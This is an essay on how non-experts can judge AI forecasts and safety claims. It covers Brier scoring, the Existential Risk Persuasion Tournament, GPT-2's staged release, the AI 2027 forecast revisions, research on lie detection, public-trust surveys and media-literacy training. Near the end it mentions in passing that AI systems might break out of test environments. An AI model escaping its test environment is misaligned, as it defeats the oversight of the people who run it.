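When a statement rules something out, people can check later whether it held. Goldman thought such checks might be a novice's best evidence for choosing between experts. His example is the claim that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Today only people who can do the astronomy know whether that is true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe can check by looking up. If someone keeps making predictions like this and keeps being right, onlookers can infer that this person has knowledge or methods they lack, without learning what these are.

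An expert's success is unlikely to be luck when there were many possible answers. Countless sequences of steps would have failed to land a spacecraft on the Moon, so the engineers who found one that worked clearly knew something. A yes-or-no prediction about AI is much easier to get right by chance. Goldman also concedes that novices can only occasionally learn the track records of the experts they must choose between.

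### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster who gave an event an 80% chance was not simply wrong if it didn't happen. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how far off the forecast was. For one event it is

*(forecast probability − outcome)²*

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

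| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score if the true chance is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.18 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

People who think an event has an 80% chance will get the best average score by saying 80%. If they claim certainty instead, they will get a perfect score most of the time, but the occasional failures will lower their average more than the successes raise it.

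A forecaster's score means little unless you know how hard the questions were. Someone who forecasts a 1% chance of rain in the Sahara every morning will have an excellent Brier score. The fair comparison is between people who answered the same questions.

### How forecasters have done on AI

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, experts on the risks being forecast and superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-term predictions, made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Long debate hardly narrowed the gap, although both groups thought powerful AI was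 about 90% likely by 2100.

A non-expert who wants to choose between these groups could check which did better on the questions that were settled sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be settled. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

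| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat the Olympiad as a yes-or-no question, the experts' Brier score was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95, where lower is better. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25.

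The four results favour the experts, but probably less heavily than they seem to. The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did, and multiplying the four ratios gives about 65. But all four questions depended on how fast language models would improve. Anyone who misjudged that would probably have missed all four, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four independent ones.

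The experts' advantage disappeared on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Perhaps the experts expected faster technical progress in general, and were more accurate on AI because progress there happened to be fast. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

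Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but not accurate enough to beat the rule that trends would continue. A non-expert would therefore do better to look for a combined forecast than to rely on one forecaster.

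The institute also found almost no relationship between how accurate participants were on these questions and how worried they were about existential risk. The tournament therefore has not yet shown which estimate to trust more, 3% or 0.38%.

More questions can be scored in 2030, and the institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts repeatedly. In its first results, from November 2025, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in 2024. People will be able to grade that forecast more easily than the panel's view that by 2040 AI will have mattered about as much as electricity or the car.

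### Failures on both sides

Predictions of rapid AI progress have a long history of failure. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ radiologists.

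Sceptics have been wrong too. In early 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI system would earn As on most of his exams before 2029. OpenAI's GPT-4 got an A on one of them within about three months. Caplan had a long record of winning public bets on other subjects, but he still misjudged how quickly AI would improve.

A forecast can start to look wrong before its date arrives, and readers can check its assumptions in the meantime. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back at an influential 2020 model of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, would arrive. A 2023 revision moved the model's median date from 2053 to 2043, and according to the essay, even 2043 now feels late. That impression could be wrong, but a reader in 2025 could already compare the model's assumptions, such as how fast computing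 gets cheaper, with five years of data.

People may be unable to grade a vague prediction even after its date has passed. Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to work out what would count as powerful AI before giving this about a 6% chance. It gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but said it would have been better if the company had also predicted some earlier steps that people could check along the way.

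### Did OpenAI cry wolf over GPT-2?

People who warn about AI are often accused of raising false alarms. In 2024, the journalist Kevin Roose said that people were starting to discount such warnings because companies kept releasing systems and the world had not ended. The best-known example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company released only a small version, which was 8% of the full model's size, according to MIT Technology Review.

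OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", although many people remember OpenAI saying it. OpenAI said it was withholding the full model because of concerns that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text, such as fake news articles and spam. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could build the same thing. It also mentioned GPT-2's mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water.

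OpenAI's announcement that it was holding back GPT-2 still drew criticism. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a case for releasing the model, though its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released it. The digital-rights group EFF argued that hinting at dangers without backing them up carries its own risks, whether or not OpenAI was right to hold the model back.

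OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. In August, when it published one about half the full size, it said that malicious use of that version or a finding by its research partners could change its plans. Neither stopped it from releasing the full model in November. By then OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no strong evidence of misuse. It added that it could not be aware of every threat.

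Whether this was a false alarm depends on which claim you judge. The claim that people *could* misuse GPT-2 was correct, because researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda. The evidence went against a claim that misuse would soon be widespread. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own report on the release, concluded that unskilled attackers were a less immediate threat than the company had thought. But OpenAI never gave a probability or a date, so nobody can compute a Brier score for its warning.

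OpenAI's caution is a weak explanation for why nothing happened, since other groups built similar models during 2019 and the full GPT-2 was available to everyone from November. By contrast, computer failures were rare in January 2000 partly because programmers had spent years preventing them. The worry about GPT-2 was partly early rather than wrong. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its later, much better models, though it did not think the models had helped them reach many more people.

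In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus argues that GPT-2 began a routine of "Scare, hype, release." In 2026, Anthropic held back a model called Claude Mythos as too dangerous, then released it two months later with added safeguards. Marcus notes that some of the people behind the GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei, now run Anthropic. But a company that was honestly worried would also warn people, study the danger, add protections and then release the model, so this sequence does little to show whether the worry was sincere. What the company did during the delay is better evidence. In 2019, OpenAI published research on misuse and a tool that recognised about 95% of GPT-2's text, which counts somewhat in its favour.

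People are sometimes accused of crying wolf when no prediction has failed. In 2023, Hinton expected AI to become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call this a false alarm until 2043. Asking for a law or a pause is also different from predicting that disaster will follow without one. A false alarm should count mainly against the person who raised it. In 2008, a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The physicists who had said it was safe were right, and his mistake is no reason to trust them less on other questions.

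### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Most research on this question is about weather. In a 2009 study of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's share of false warnings raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. This is probably because people who have often taken shelter for nothing are slower to do it again.

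A 2019 study by JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto found no such effect in a survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The share of false warnings in a person's county did not predict whether they would take protective action. It was also unrelated to people's own estimates of that share, and people thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. The survey relied on people's reports of what they do, whereas Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, so the newer study does not refute the older one.

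An experiment suggests that people are more likely to heed warnings that include a probability, even when some are false alarms. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) had participants decide each night whether to pay for salt on a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Making false alarms slightly less frequent did not significantly change how often people followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast made them follow the advice more often and make better decisions. A forecast of "a 30% chance of ice" also gives people less reason to feel misled if no ice forms.

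AI warnings differ from weather warnings in ways that could make the effect stronger or weaker. Tornado warnings come from one agency, and residents have seen what tornadoes do. Warnings about AI come from companies, campaigners and academics, and a listener may hold one speaker's mistake against the rest.

A sensible warning system also has to produce false alarms. The precaution in the earlier example costs 20 and prevents a loss of 1,000, so it is worth taking against a danger with a 5% chance. People who took it against 20 such dangers would spend 400 and, on average, prevent one loss of 1,000. They would be right to act on all 20 alarms, even though about 19 would be false. False alarms therefore count against a speaker only if there were more of them than the speaker's own probabilities implied.

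### A forecaster who keeps changing the date

Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee, has an unusually detailed record as a forecaster. In 2021 he wrote a blog post describing how AI might develop up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got nearly all of it right. One exception was that he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. The praise comes from Scott Alexander, who worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, but readers can check the post themselves.

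When many people make predictions, a lucky forecaster can look skilled. If 1,024 people each toss a coin to predict ten yes-or-no events, on average one of them will get all ten right. Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and Kokotajlo's post became famous because it did well. The forecasts he made after people started paying attention are a fairer test.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, contains predictions that can be checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events and concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. For example, they had predicted that the best score on a test of fixing software bugs would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, was slightly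 higher than the $18 billion they had predicted.

The overall grade depends on how you combine such results. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75% in the original analysis, but Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred a lower figure, 65%, and explained why. A critic quoted by Second Thoughts objects that the 65% mostly reflects things like test scores and data centres, and that AI's speedup of programmers' work was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. The forecasters deserve credit for publishing enough for people to have this argument.

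They have also changed their main forecast several times. The table gives the dates by which Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland thought there was an even chance of AGI, meaning here an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The last row comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the others come from its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

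| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Newspapers reported around the start of 2026 that the AI 2027 team had pushed back its prediction of doom in 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved their forecasts later, but by less than the reports suggested, because journalists compared their earlier mode, the single most likely year, with a later median. If you give AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in each of the next two years and the remaining 50% spread thinly over later years, your mode is 2027 but your median is the end of 2029. The team was partly to blame for the confusion, since it had put the mode in the title and, as it admits, had not reported its medians very prominently.

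The dates then moved closer again. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had changed little and they felt somewhat more confident, because three methods of predicting when AI could replace human programmers gave similar dates. The same people had chosen the assumptions for all three methods, so the agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

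Less than three months later, they changed their forecasts sharply. METR, an organisation that measures AI systems' abilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. All the forecasters now thought that AI would probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo, who had previously expected this soonest, had given it only an even chance of happening before 2029.

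### Learning or evasion?

A changed forecast can be a sign of honesty or a way to avoid being wrong. Someone who says every year that an event is three years away, without mentioning that the date has moved, is not learning. If forecasters use their evidence well, an outsider should not be able to guess whether their next revision will be earlier or later. Kokotajlo's dates have moved both ways, which is reassuring.

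It also helps if forecasters say what evidence changed their minds, and if that evidence could have come out differently. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland cited measurements showing that AI could complete longer programming tasks than they had expected. But Kokotajlo also changed his estimate of how long those tasks would have to be before AI could replace programmers. He lowered it from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. That may have been good judgement, but readers can't check it as they can check the measurements.

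The November update does well on admitting error. Lifland and colleagues published the 4% figure themselves, suggested reasons why their model had failed, and said that they could not reach strong conclusions about which reasons were right. They also kept their earlier forecast for the same milestone available, so readers could compare them directly. Kokotajlo and Lifland had also offered $500 in thanks to a critic who found mistakes in the model behind *AI 2027*, although they maintained that their main conclusion stood.

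An honestly revised forecast can still be wrong. People who were surprised in November, after becoming more confident in August, could be surprised again. METR said it would not be astonished if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, so the update is based on an uncertain estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees the dates should move closer, but puts the chance of the 2027 milestone at slightly under 50%. He also thinks people who changed their minds because of METR's report should have done so months earlier, when AI companies were already describing their own progress.

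*My AI Predictions for 2027*, written by a sceptic, predicts that AI will not have fully automated AI research by the end of that year. The sceptic recorded the predictions in advance so that they could fairly claim credit if they were right. In early 2028, people should be able to compare this forecast with the one by Lifland and colleagues, who assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI development but called for a pause in the same update. If companies agreed to a pause, the milestone might not arrive in 2027, and the comparison wouldn't show which forecast was better.

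### What a record cannot show

Even perfect records can mislead people who rely on them too heavily. *Track Records*, by the philosopher Alice Huang, describes a simulated community of scientists trying to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tossed the coin, predicted the next toss and could see how accurate everyone's earlier predictions had been. The group ended up less accurate when its members gave weight to the opinions of those with the best records than when they relied only on their own tosses. It also became worse at recognising its real experts, because everyone settled too early on the views of a few people. Unlike the simulated scientists, real ones can explain their reasons to one another, but followers of a famous AI forecaster could easily make the same mistake.

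Skill at predicting one thing may also not carry over to another. Someone could be excellent at predicting AI's test scores, which the tournament asked people to do, and have no insight into whether people will keep control of AI.

Finally, no forecaster's track record can include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to check it. Anyone who checks in 2040 will find that AI has not caused extinction, however high the risk was. Philosophers disagree about how much survivors can infer from having survived, but it would be rash to treat each safe year as proof that the warnings were wrong. Forecasters can build a track record on lesser events, such as how often AI systems will break out of test environments or how quickly attackers will get past a new safeguard. Those who are right about such events will have earned some trust on closely related questions.

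## Do people trust AI claims too much or too little, and can they learn to judge better?

Someone who has looked into a speaker's record and motives can still believe a false claim or reject a true one. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote *Epistemic Vigilance*, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* that the second mistake is more common, although many people assume the public mostly makes the first.

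### Are people gullible?

Mercier gives his reasons in an interview, *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*. If you point to show a chimpanzee where something is, it will usually ignore you, because chimpanzees have little reason to trust one another. Humans take in vastly more information from others than any other ape does, and Mercier thinks they can do so safely because they check it. On this view, people started out doubtful rather than gullible, and vigilance let them believe more of what others told them.

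Mercier's main example of misplaced doubt is vaccination. Some people have opposed it in every society that has tried it, but for different reasons. Opponents once said that smallpox inoculation would turn people into cows, and more recently that vaccines cause autism. He infers that the doubt comes first and people pick up the reasons later. Giving a healthy baby something derived from a disease seems wrong to many people, and they reject good evidence that conflicts with that feeling.

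People can resist claims about AI in the same way. Unusually good forecasters were too sceptical when they gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But false claims can also seem intuitively right. The false story of the drone that killed its operator spread easily, perhaps because people already knew many stories about machines that turn on their makers.

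Some of the best evidence for Mercier comes from research on news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated true headlines and headlines that fact-checkers had found false. People told them apart well, rating the true ones 1.12 standard deviations higher on average. They made slightly bigger mistakes about true headlines than about false ones. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), the unweighted average rating was 0.60 for true headlines, which is 0.40 too low, and 0.36 for false ones, which is 0.36 too high.

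People were biased towards doubting headlines that went against their political side, but showed no clear bias either way on headlines that favoured it. They were about equally good at telling true headlines from false ones in both cases.

These results may overstate how well the public can judge claims. Fact-checkers choose which stories to check, and they cannot check a forecast about 2040. A plainly false story is also easier to spot than an exaggerated account of a real test result.

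### Do listeners catch liars, or do few people lie?

People do much worse when they have to judge whether someone is lying. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) combined results from 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths without training or special equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, so they erred towards belief, unlike the people who rated headlines, who were too doubtful.

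A feeling that someone is lying is very weak evidence. Listeners suspect about 47% of liars and 39% of honest people, a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Suppose you thought there was a 10% chance that an executive was lying about a safety test. If the executive then struck you as dishonest, that chance would rise to only about 12%.

In *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013), the philosopher Kourken Michaelian uses this research to challenge the theory of epistemic vigilance. Sperber and colleagues had suggested that people might need vigilance to communicate at all, because of the risk of deception. Michaelian replies that people can look out for lies without catching them. The experiments with children and faces that Sperber and colleagues cite show that people form opinions about whom to trust, but they don't show that these opinions are accurate when people haven't been told who the liars are.

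The results are poor partly because liars give few useful signs. In a study covering 75 countries, 64% of people said that liars look away. Michaelian cites a review of 46 studies that tested this. Five found that liars looked away more often, six found that honest people did, and 35 found no relationship. Police officers are no better than students at spotting lies, and training helps little. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) reports that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent, so they may disbelieve an honest expert who gets flustered on television.

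Michaelian prefers an explanation by the communication researcher Timothy Levine for why people do slightly better than chance at detecting lies. A few people lie so badly that almost everyone notices, and with the rest, listeners can only guess. Similarly, on a test of 100 true-or-false questions, ten very easy and 90 impossible, nearly everybody would score about 55.

Even if listeners miss most lies, Michaelian argues, they can usually rely on what others tell them because most people seldom lie. Lying takes effort, because a liar has to invent a consistent story and suppress the truth while watching how the listener reacts. It also makes most people uncomfortable, and liars who get caught lose other people's trust. Checking what people say is tiring too, and close questioning can offend an honest speaker. Michaelian concludes that it makes sense to believe people by default and investigate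 only when something seems odd.

Sperber replied in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013) that people are honest largely because their listeners are vigilant. Vigilance may deter lies even if it rarely catches them, just as a ticket inspector who catches hardly anyone may still be the reason most passengers buy a ticket.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as vigilance. Michaelian counts only noticing a lie while someone is telling it. He accepts that people often discover lies later, from physical evidence or from somebody else, and that this discourages lying, but he calls this ordinary sensitivity to evidence. If vigilance includes these later discoveries, he has conceded quite a lot to Sperber. Vigilant listeners also seem to be responsible for some of the effort of lying, because a liar who expected no one to check would have less need to keep the story consistent.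 Michaelian's evidence is still a good reason not to rely on your impression of whether a speaker is sincere.

Michaelian's reasons for expecting people to be honest apply less well to organisations that make AI safety claims. A company can spend weeks writing a statement and share the work among many people, so it avoids much of the strain of lying face to face. It also has less reason to fear being caught if nobody outside the company can test its model.

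Mistakes are probably a bigger problem with these claims than lies. Hinton and LeCun cannot both be right about the danger of AI, but there is no sign that either is lying. Michaelian sets mistakes aside, suggesting that people are generally competent because false beliefs tend to harm those who hold them. That is a good reason to trust people about which berries are poisonous, but a weaker one for trusting AI forecasts, because someone with a false belief about what AI will do in 2040 may go years without being harmed by it.

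### What surveys of public trust measure

Americans have become more worried about AI. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. In the survey, 52% said they were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in everyday life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned, and 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years.

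Overall concern was the same as in 2023, but the trends for younger and older adults were opposite. Over those three years, the share more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. The two groups could differ without either having judged the evidence badly, since a 25-year-old has far more working years to lose.

People may worry about AI because they believe the companies' warnings or because they doubt the companies' reassurances, so concern about AI isn't a measure of distrust. The survey also took place before Coxon's resignation, so it can't show how people reacted to him.

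Pew Research Center (2026) came closer to measuring trust in a February survey of 5,119 American adults. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 67% did not trust the government to regulate AI, and 59% distrusted companies to manage it responsibly. These answers are about how people expect institutions to behave. A person could distrust a company to put safety before profit and still believe its published test results, or trust the government's intentions but doubt that its officials understand AI.

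The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center reported in 2025 that Americans also viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they feared that AI scientists' work was having unintended consequences. Opinions of AI scientists divided less by political party than opinions of climate scientists did. But people who are careless about the effects of their work can still be truthful about what they have found. Someone who thinks AI scientists are reckless also has a reason to listen when those scientists describe their own work as reckless.

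Survey answers may also reveal little about how seriously people take a claim. Mercier distinguishes intuitive beliefs, which guide what people do, from reflective beliefs, which people can hold just as firmly but hardly act on. Someone who tells a pollster that AI may end the world but keeps paying into a pension may hold only a reflective belief, or may not know what else to do.

### Why suspicion is not good judgement

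None of these surveys can show whether people trust AI claims too much or too little, because they do not compare trust with whether the claims were true. Low trust is a sign of good judgement only if people trust false claims less than true ones. Suppose a reader comes across 100 AI safety claims, half of them true. The table shows how two changes would affect the reader's judgement.

| | True claims believed, out of 50 | False claims believed, out of 50 | Claims judged correctly, out of 100 |
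|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 35 | 20 | 65 |
| More suspicious of everything | 25 | 10 | 65 |
| Better at telling claims apart | 40 | 15 | 75 |

If general suspicion leads a reader to reject ten more false claims and ten more true ones, they are right exactly as often as before. They may still think their judgment has improved, because people are more likely to hear about the hoaxes they avoided than about the sound warnings they ignored.

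The result depends on how many of the claims are true. If only 20 of the 100 were true, the same increase in suspicion would raise the number of correct judgements from 62 to 74. If 80 were true, it would lower the number from 68 to 56. Becoming more suspicious therefore helps someone who gets most of their AI news from a bad source, although changing the source would help more. Some mistakes can also do more harm than others. If ignoring a real danger is much worse than worrying about an imaginary one, a reader who becomes more suspicious of warnings may be worse off even if they are right just as often.

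People who decide that all AI companies are liars stop believing exaggerated warnings and empty reassurances, but they also stop believing the admissions of faults that companies have little reason to invent.

### Do tests for experts help people who trust the wrong ones?

Goldman's list of sources of evidence about experts was meant to help novices tell reliable experts from unreliable ones. In a 2011 paper on democracy and scientific testimony, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson was also hopeful that citizens could do this. She ranked people by expertise, from those with a first degree, through those with a doctorate and active researchers, to winners of major grants and awards. She thought citizens could find a speaker's rank with a simple web search.

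In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) agrees that these are the right things to look for and that people already look for them. But he denies that they help much when a person has no idea whom to trust or already trusts the wrong people.

Levy argues that novices lack the expertise needed to apply the tests properly. One reason is that a skilled debater can outshine a real expert. Sperber similarly says in PERITIA's *Watch Dan Sperber on Trust versus Argument* that an expert's argument that listeners can't assess may impress or intimidate them without giving them a reason to believe it. Both sides of a long dispute can also usually find people with excellent credentials. For example, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported the "merchants of doubt".

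It is especially hard for an outsider to judge whether scientists reached their views independently. Scientists have to rely on one another, as when a biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust. Critics of a scientific consensus often call this groupthink. To tell whether the critics are right, an outsider would need to know how much reliance is normal in that field, which can differ even between branches of one discipline.

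Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert judges a question in someone else's field. An expert on viruses, for example, may not be competent to say whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs. Levy argues that if experts are unreliable outside their own fields, novices who try to settle a dispute between experts must be at least as unreliable.

Levy thinks that in practice people extend the trust they already have. For example, Rosa might trust universities and the main scientific journals, while Tom trusts a podcaster who says that AI companies invented the danger to sell shares. Both want to know whether to believe a professor who warns about AI. Rosa finds that the professor has a chair at a good university and has published in a journal she respects. Tom finds that the professor once took money from a foundation the podcaster considers corrupt, and that every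 other guest on the podcast agrees with the podcaster. Both have checked credentials, interests and agreement, and both end up more confident in what they already thought. If Tom made a mistake, it was in trusting the podcaster before he checked anything about the professor.

The debate over AI gives plenty of support to Levy's view. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all rank at the top of Anderson's hierarchy, so it can't help anyone choose between them. Each side accuses the other of having something to gain. Even track records are open to dispute, since AI progress was either 65% or 17% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, depending on what the grader measured. Levy's advice to "trust well" doesn't help much here either. Someone who trusts universities and scientific academies will arrive at the consensus on climate change, but there is no such consensus on the danger of AI, so the same trust leads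 to experts who contradict one another.

Other cases favour Goldman and Anderson. Readers who asked how Colonel Hamilton knew about the drone test would have found no answer in the story, whichever experts they trusted. Anyone with a calculator can work out that "4.16 times more accurate" was a ratio of odds. Levy himself says that people with no idea how ChatGPT works can see whether it is working. He adds that disputes with such obvious answers tend not to last, so if a test could settle a dispute, people would usually have used it already.

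That reply is more convincing for old disputes than for new ones. People have argued about climate change for decades and have probably learned most of what they can from Goldman's tests. AI systems do new things every few months, and some of these settle disagreements among experts. A person who said in 2024 that AI would not reach gold-medal standard in mathematics for decades has lost some credibility with anyone who remembers the prediction. But these events, like other records of predicting AI's abilities, are little help in judging who is right about whether humans will stay in control.

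Levy may also expect too much of the tests. He asks whether they can give a novice good grounds for trust that don't depend on trusting anyone else, and they probably can't. But most people trust several sources that don't always agree. If Tom's podcaster says AI can't really break into computer networks, but his sister, who works in computer security, says it can, then someone Tom already trusts has given him a reason to doubt the podcaster. Levy accepts that a reminder to check an expert's funding or credentials can sometimes help, but it helps people like Tom only if at least one of the sources they trust is reliable.

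Mercier is more optimistic than Levy about persuasion, but he says something similar. He points to dozens of experiments in which people changed their minds in the right direction, if not always far enough, after hearing a good, fact-based argument from an authority they trusted. Tom may not meet that last condition. Levy concludes that improving the signals people receive would be better than teaching people to read them more carefully. When towns grew too large for buyers to know every seller, people developed trade associations and other ways of vouching for strangers, and he thinks we now need something similar for information.

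### Can people learn to judge sources?

Formal education does not seem to teach people to tell true news from false. In pooled data from American experiments, people with more education were not significantly better at it. Researchers have therefore tested more specific lessons.

One method is psychological inoculation, which shows people a weak example of a manipulative technique so that they recognise it later. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They concluded that inoculation games and videos both made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious or more credulous in general.

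Another team analysed 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and came to almost the opposite conclusion. They found that inoculation and media literacy lessons made people more likely to call any item false, without making them better at telling true from false. If that is right, these lessons produce the result in the second row of the table, not the third.

The two effects are easy to confuse. Altay and Pfänder point out in *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* that researchers have usually scored people by subtracting their ratings of false news from their ratings of true news. General suspicion can change this score even if people's ability stays the same. For example, suppose true claims seem more plausible on average, and a reader believes every claim that seems plausible enough. The reader might believe 69% of true claims and 31% of false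 ones, a difference of 38 percentage points. If they then demand more plausibility before believing anything, the figures might fall to 31% and 7%, a difference of 24 points, even though they can tell true from false just as well as before.

Both large analyses used methods that separate ability from suspicion, so this problem doesn't explain why they disagree. A reader without statistical training can't tell which is right, which illustrates Levy's point. Until researchers know why the results differ, it would be unwise to assume that a short game or video gives people more than a little extra discernment.

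These lessons may also be a poor guide to AI safety claims. Some teach people to be wary of emotional language. Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives" is emotional, but that doesn't make his warning false, and a misleading safety report can use the same neutral language as an accurate one.

Another approach teaches people to find out what others say about a source before they read it closely. The education researchers Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched historians, Stanford undergraduates and professional fact-checkers assess unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on the site, where an official-looking name or logo often misled them. The fact-checkers quickly opened other pages to see who was behind the site. They reached better conclusions in less time. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. In a later study of 499 high-school students in one American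 school district, Wineburg and other colleagues found that those who had six lessons in lateral reading improved more at judging online sources than those in similar classes who had none.

A reader who uses lateral reading would soon learn that Pull the Plug is a campaign against AI, or that AISI belongs to the British government. This helps because many AI claims come from organisations with neutral-sounding names, but it is less useful when the speaker is already well known. Searches for Hinton and LeCun both turn up the Turing Award, along with pages by admirers and critics, and the reader still has to decide which pages to believe.

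Lessons on judging AI claims could use old predictions whose results are now known. Teachers could mix correct forecasts, such as early ones that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, with failed ones, such as Hinton's prediction about radiologists, and remove the forecasters' names. Students would practise on claims like the ones they will meet, and would find out straight away whether they had judged correctly. Teachers would need to count the true claims students rejected as well as the false ones they believed, because otherwise a course that taught students to doubt everything would look like a success.

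## Which outside checks can stand in for one's own?

Readers can sometimes rely on an institution that has run a laboratory's tests or examined the results, since no course on judging sources will enable them to rerun the tests themselves. Choosing that institution already takes some well-placed trust, as Levy's argument implies, but people manage this in other parts of life. Sperber and colleagues give the example of search engines. Most people do not know how a search engine ranks pages, but they have seen that it usually finds what they need, and they still read the top result with some caution.

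### How an institution can do better than its members

People tend to look mainly for reasons that support their own side. This makes a person thinking alone unreliable, but Sperber and colleagues argue that it can help a group. Each member makes the best case for one view and looks for faults in the others, which takes less work than having everyone search for every argument. This works only if the members start out disagreeing and want to find the right answer. When people who already agree talk among themselves, they tend to adopt a more extreme version of their view.

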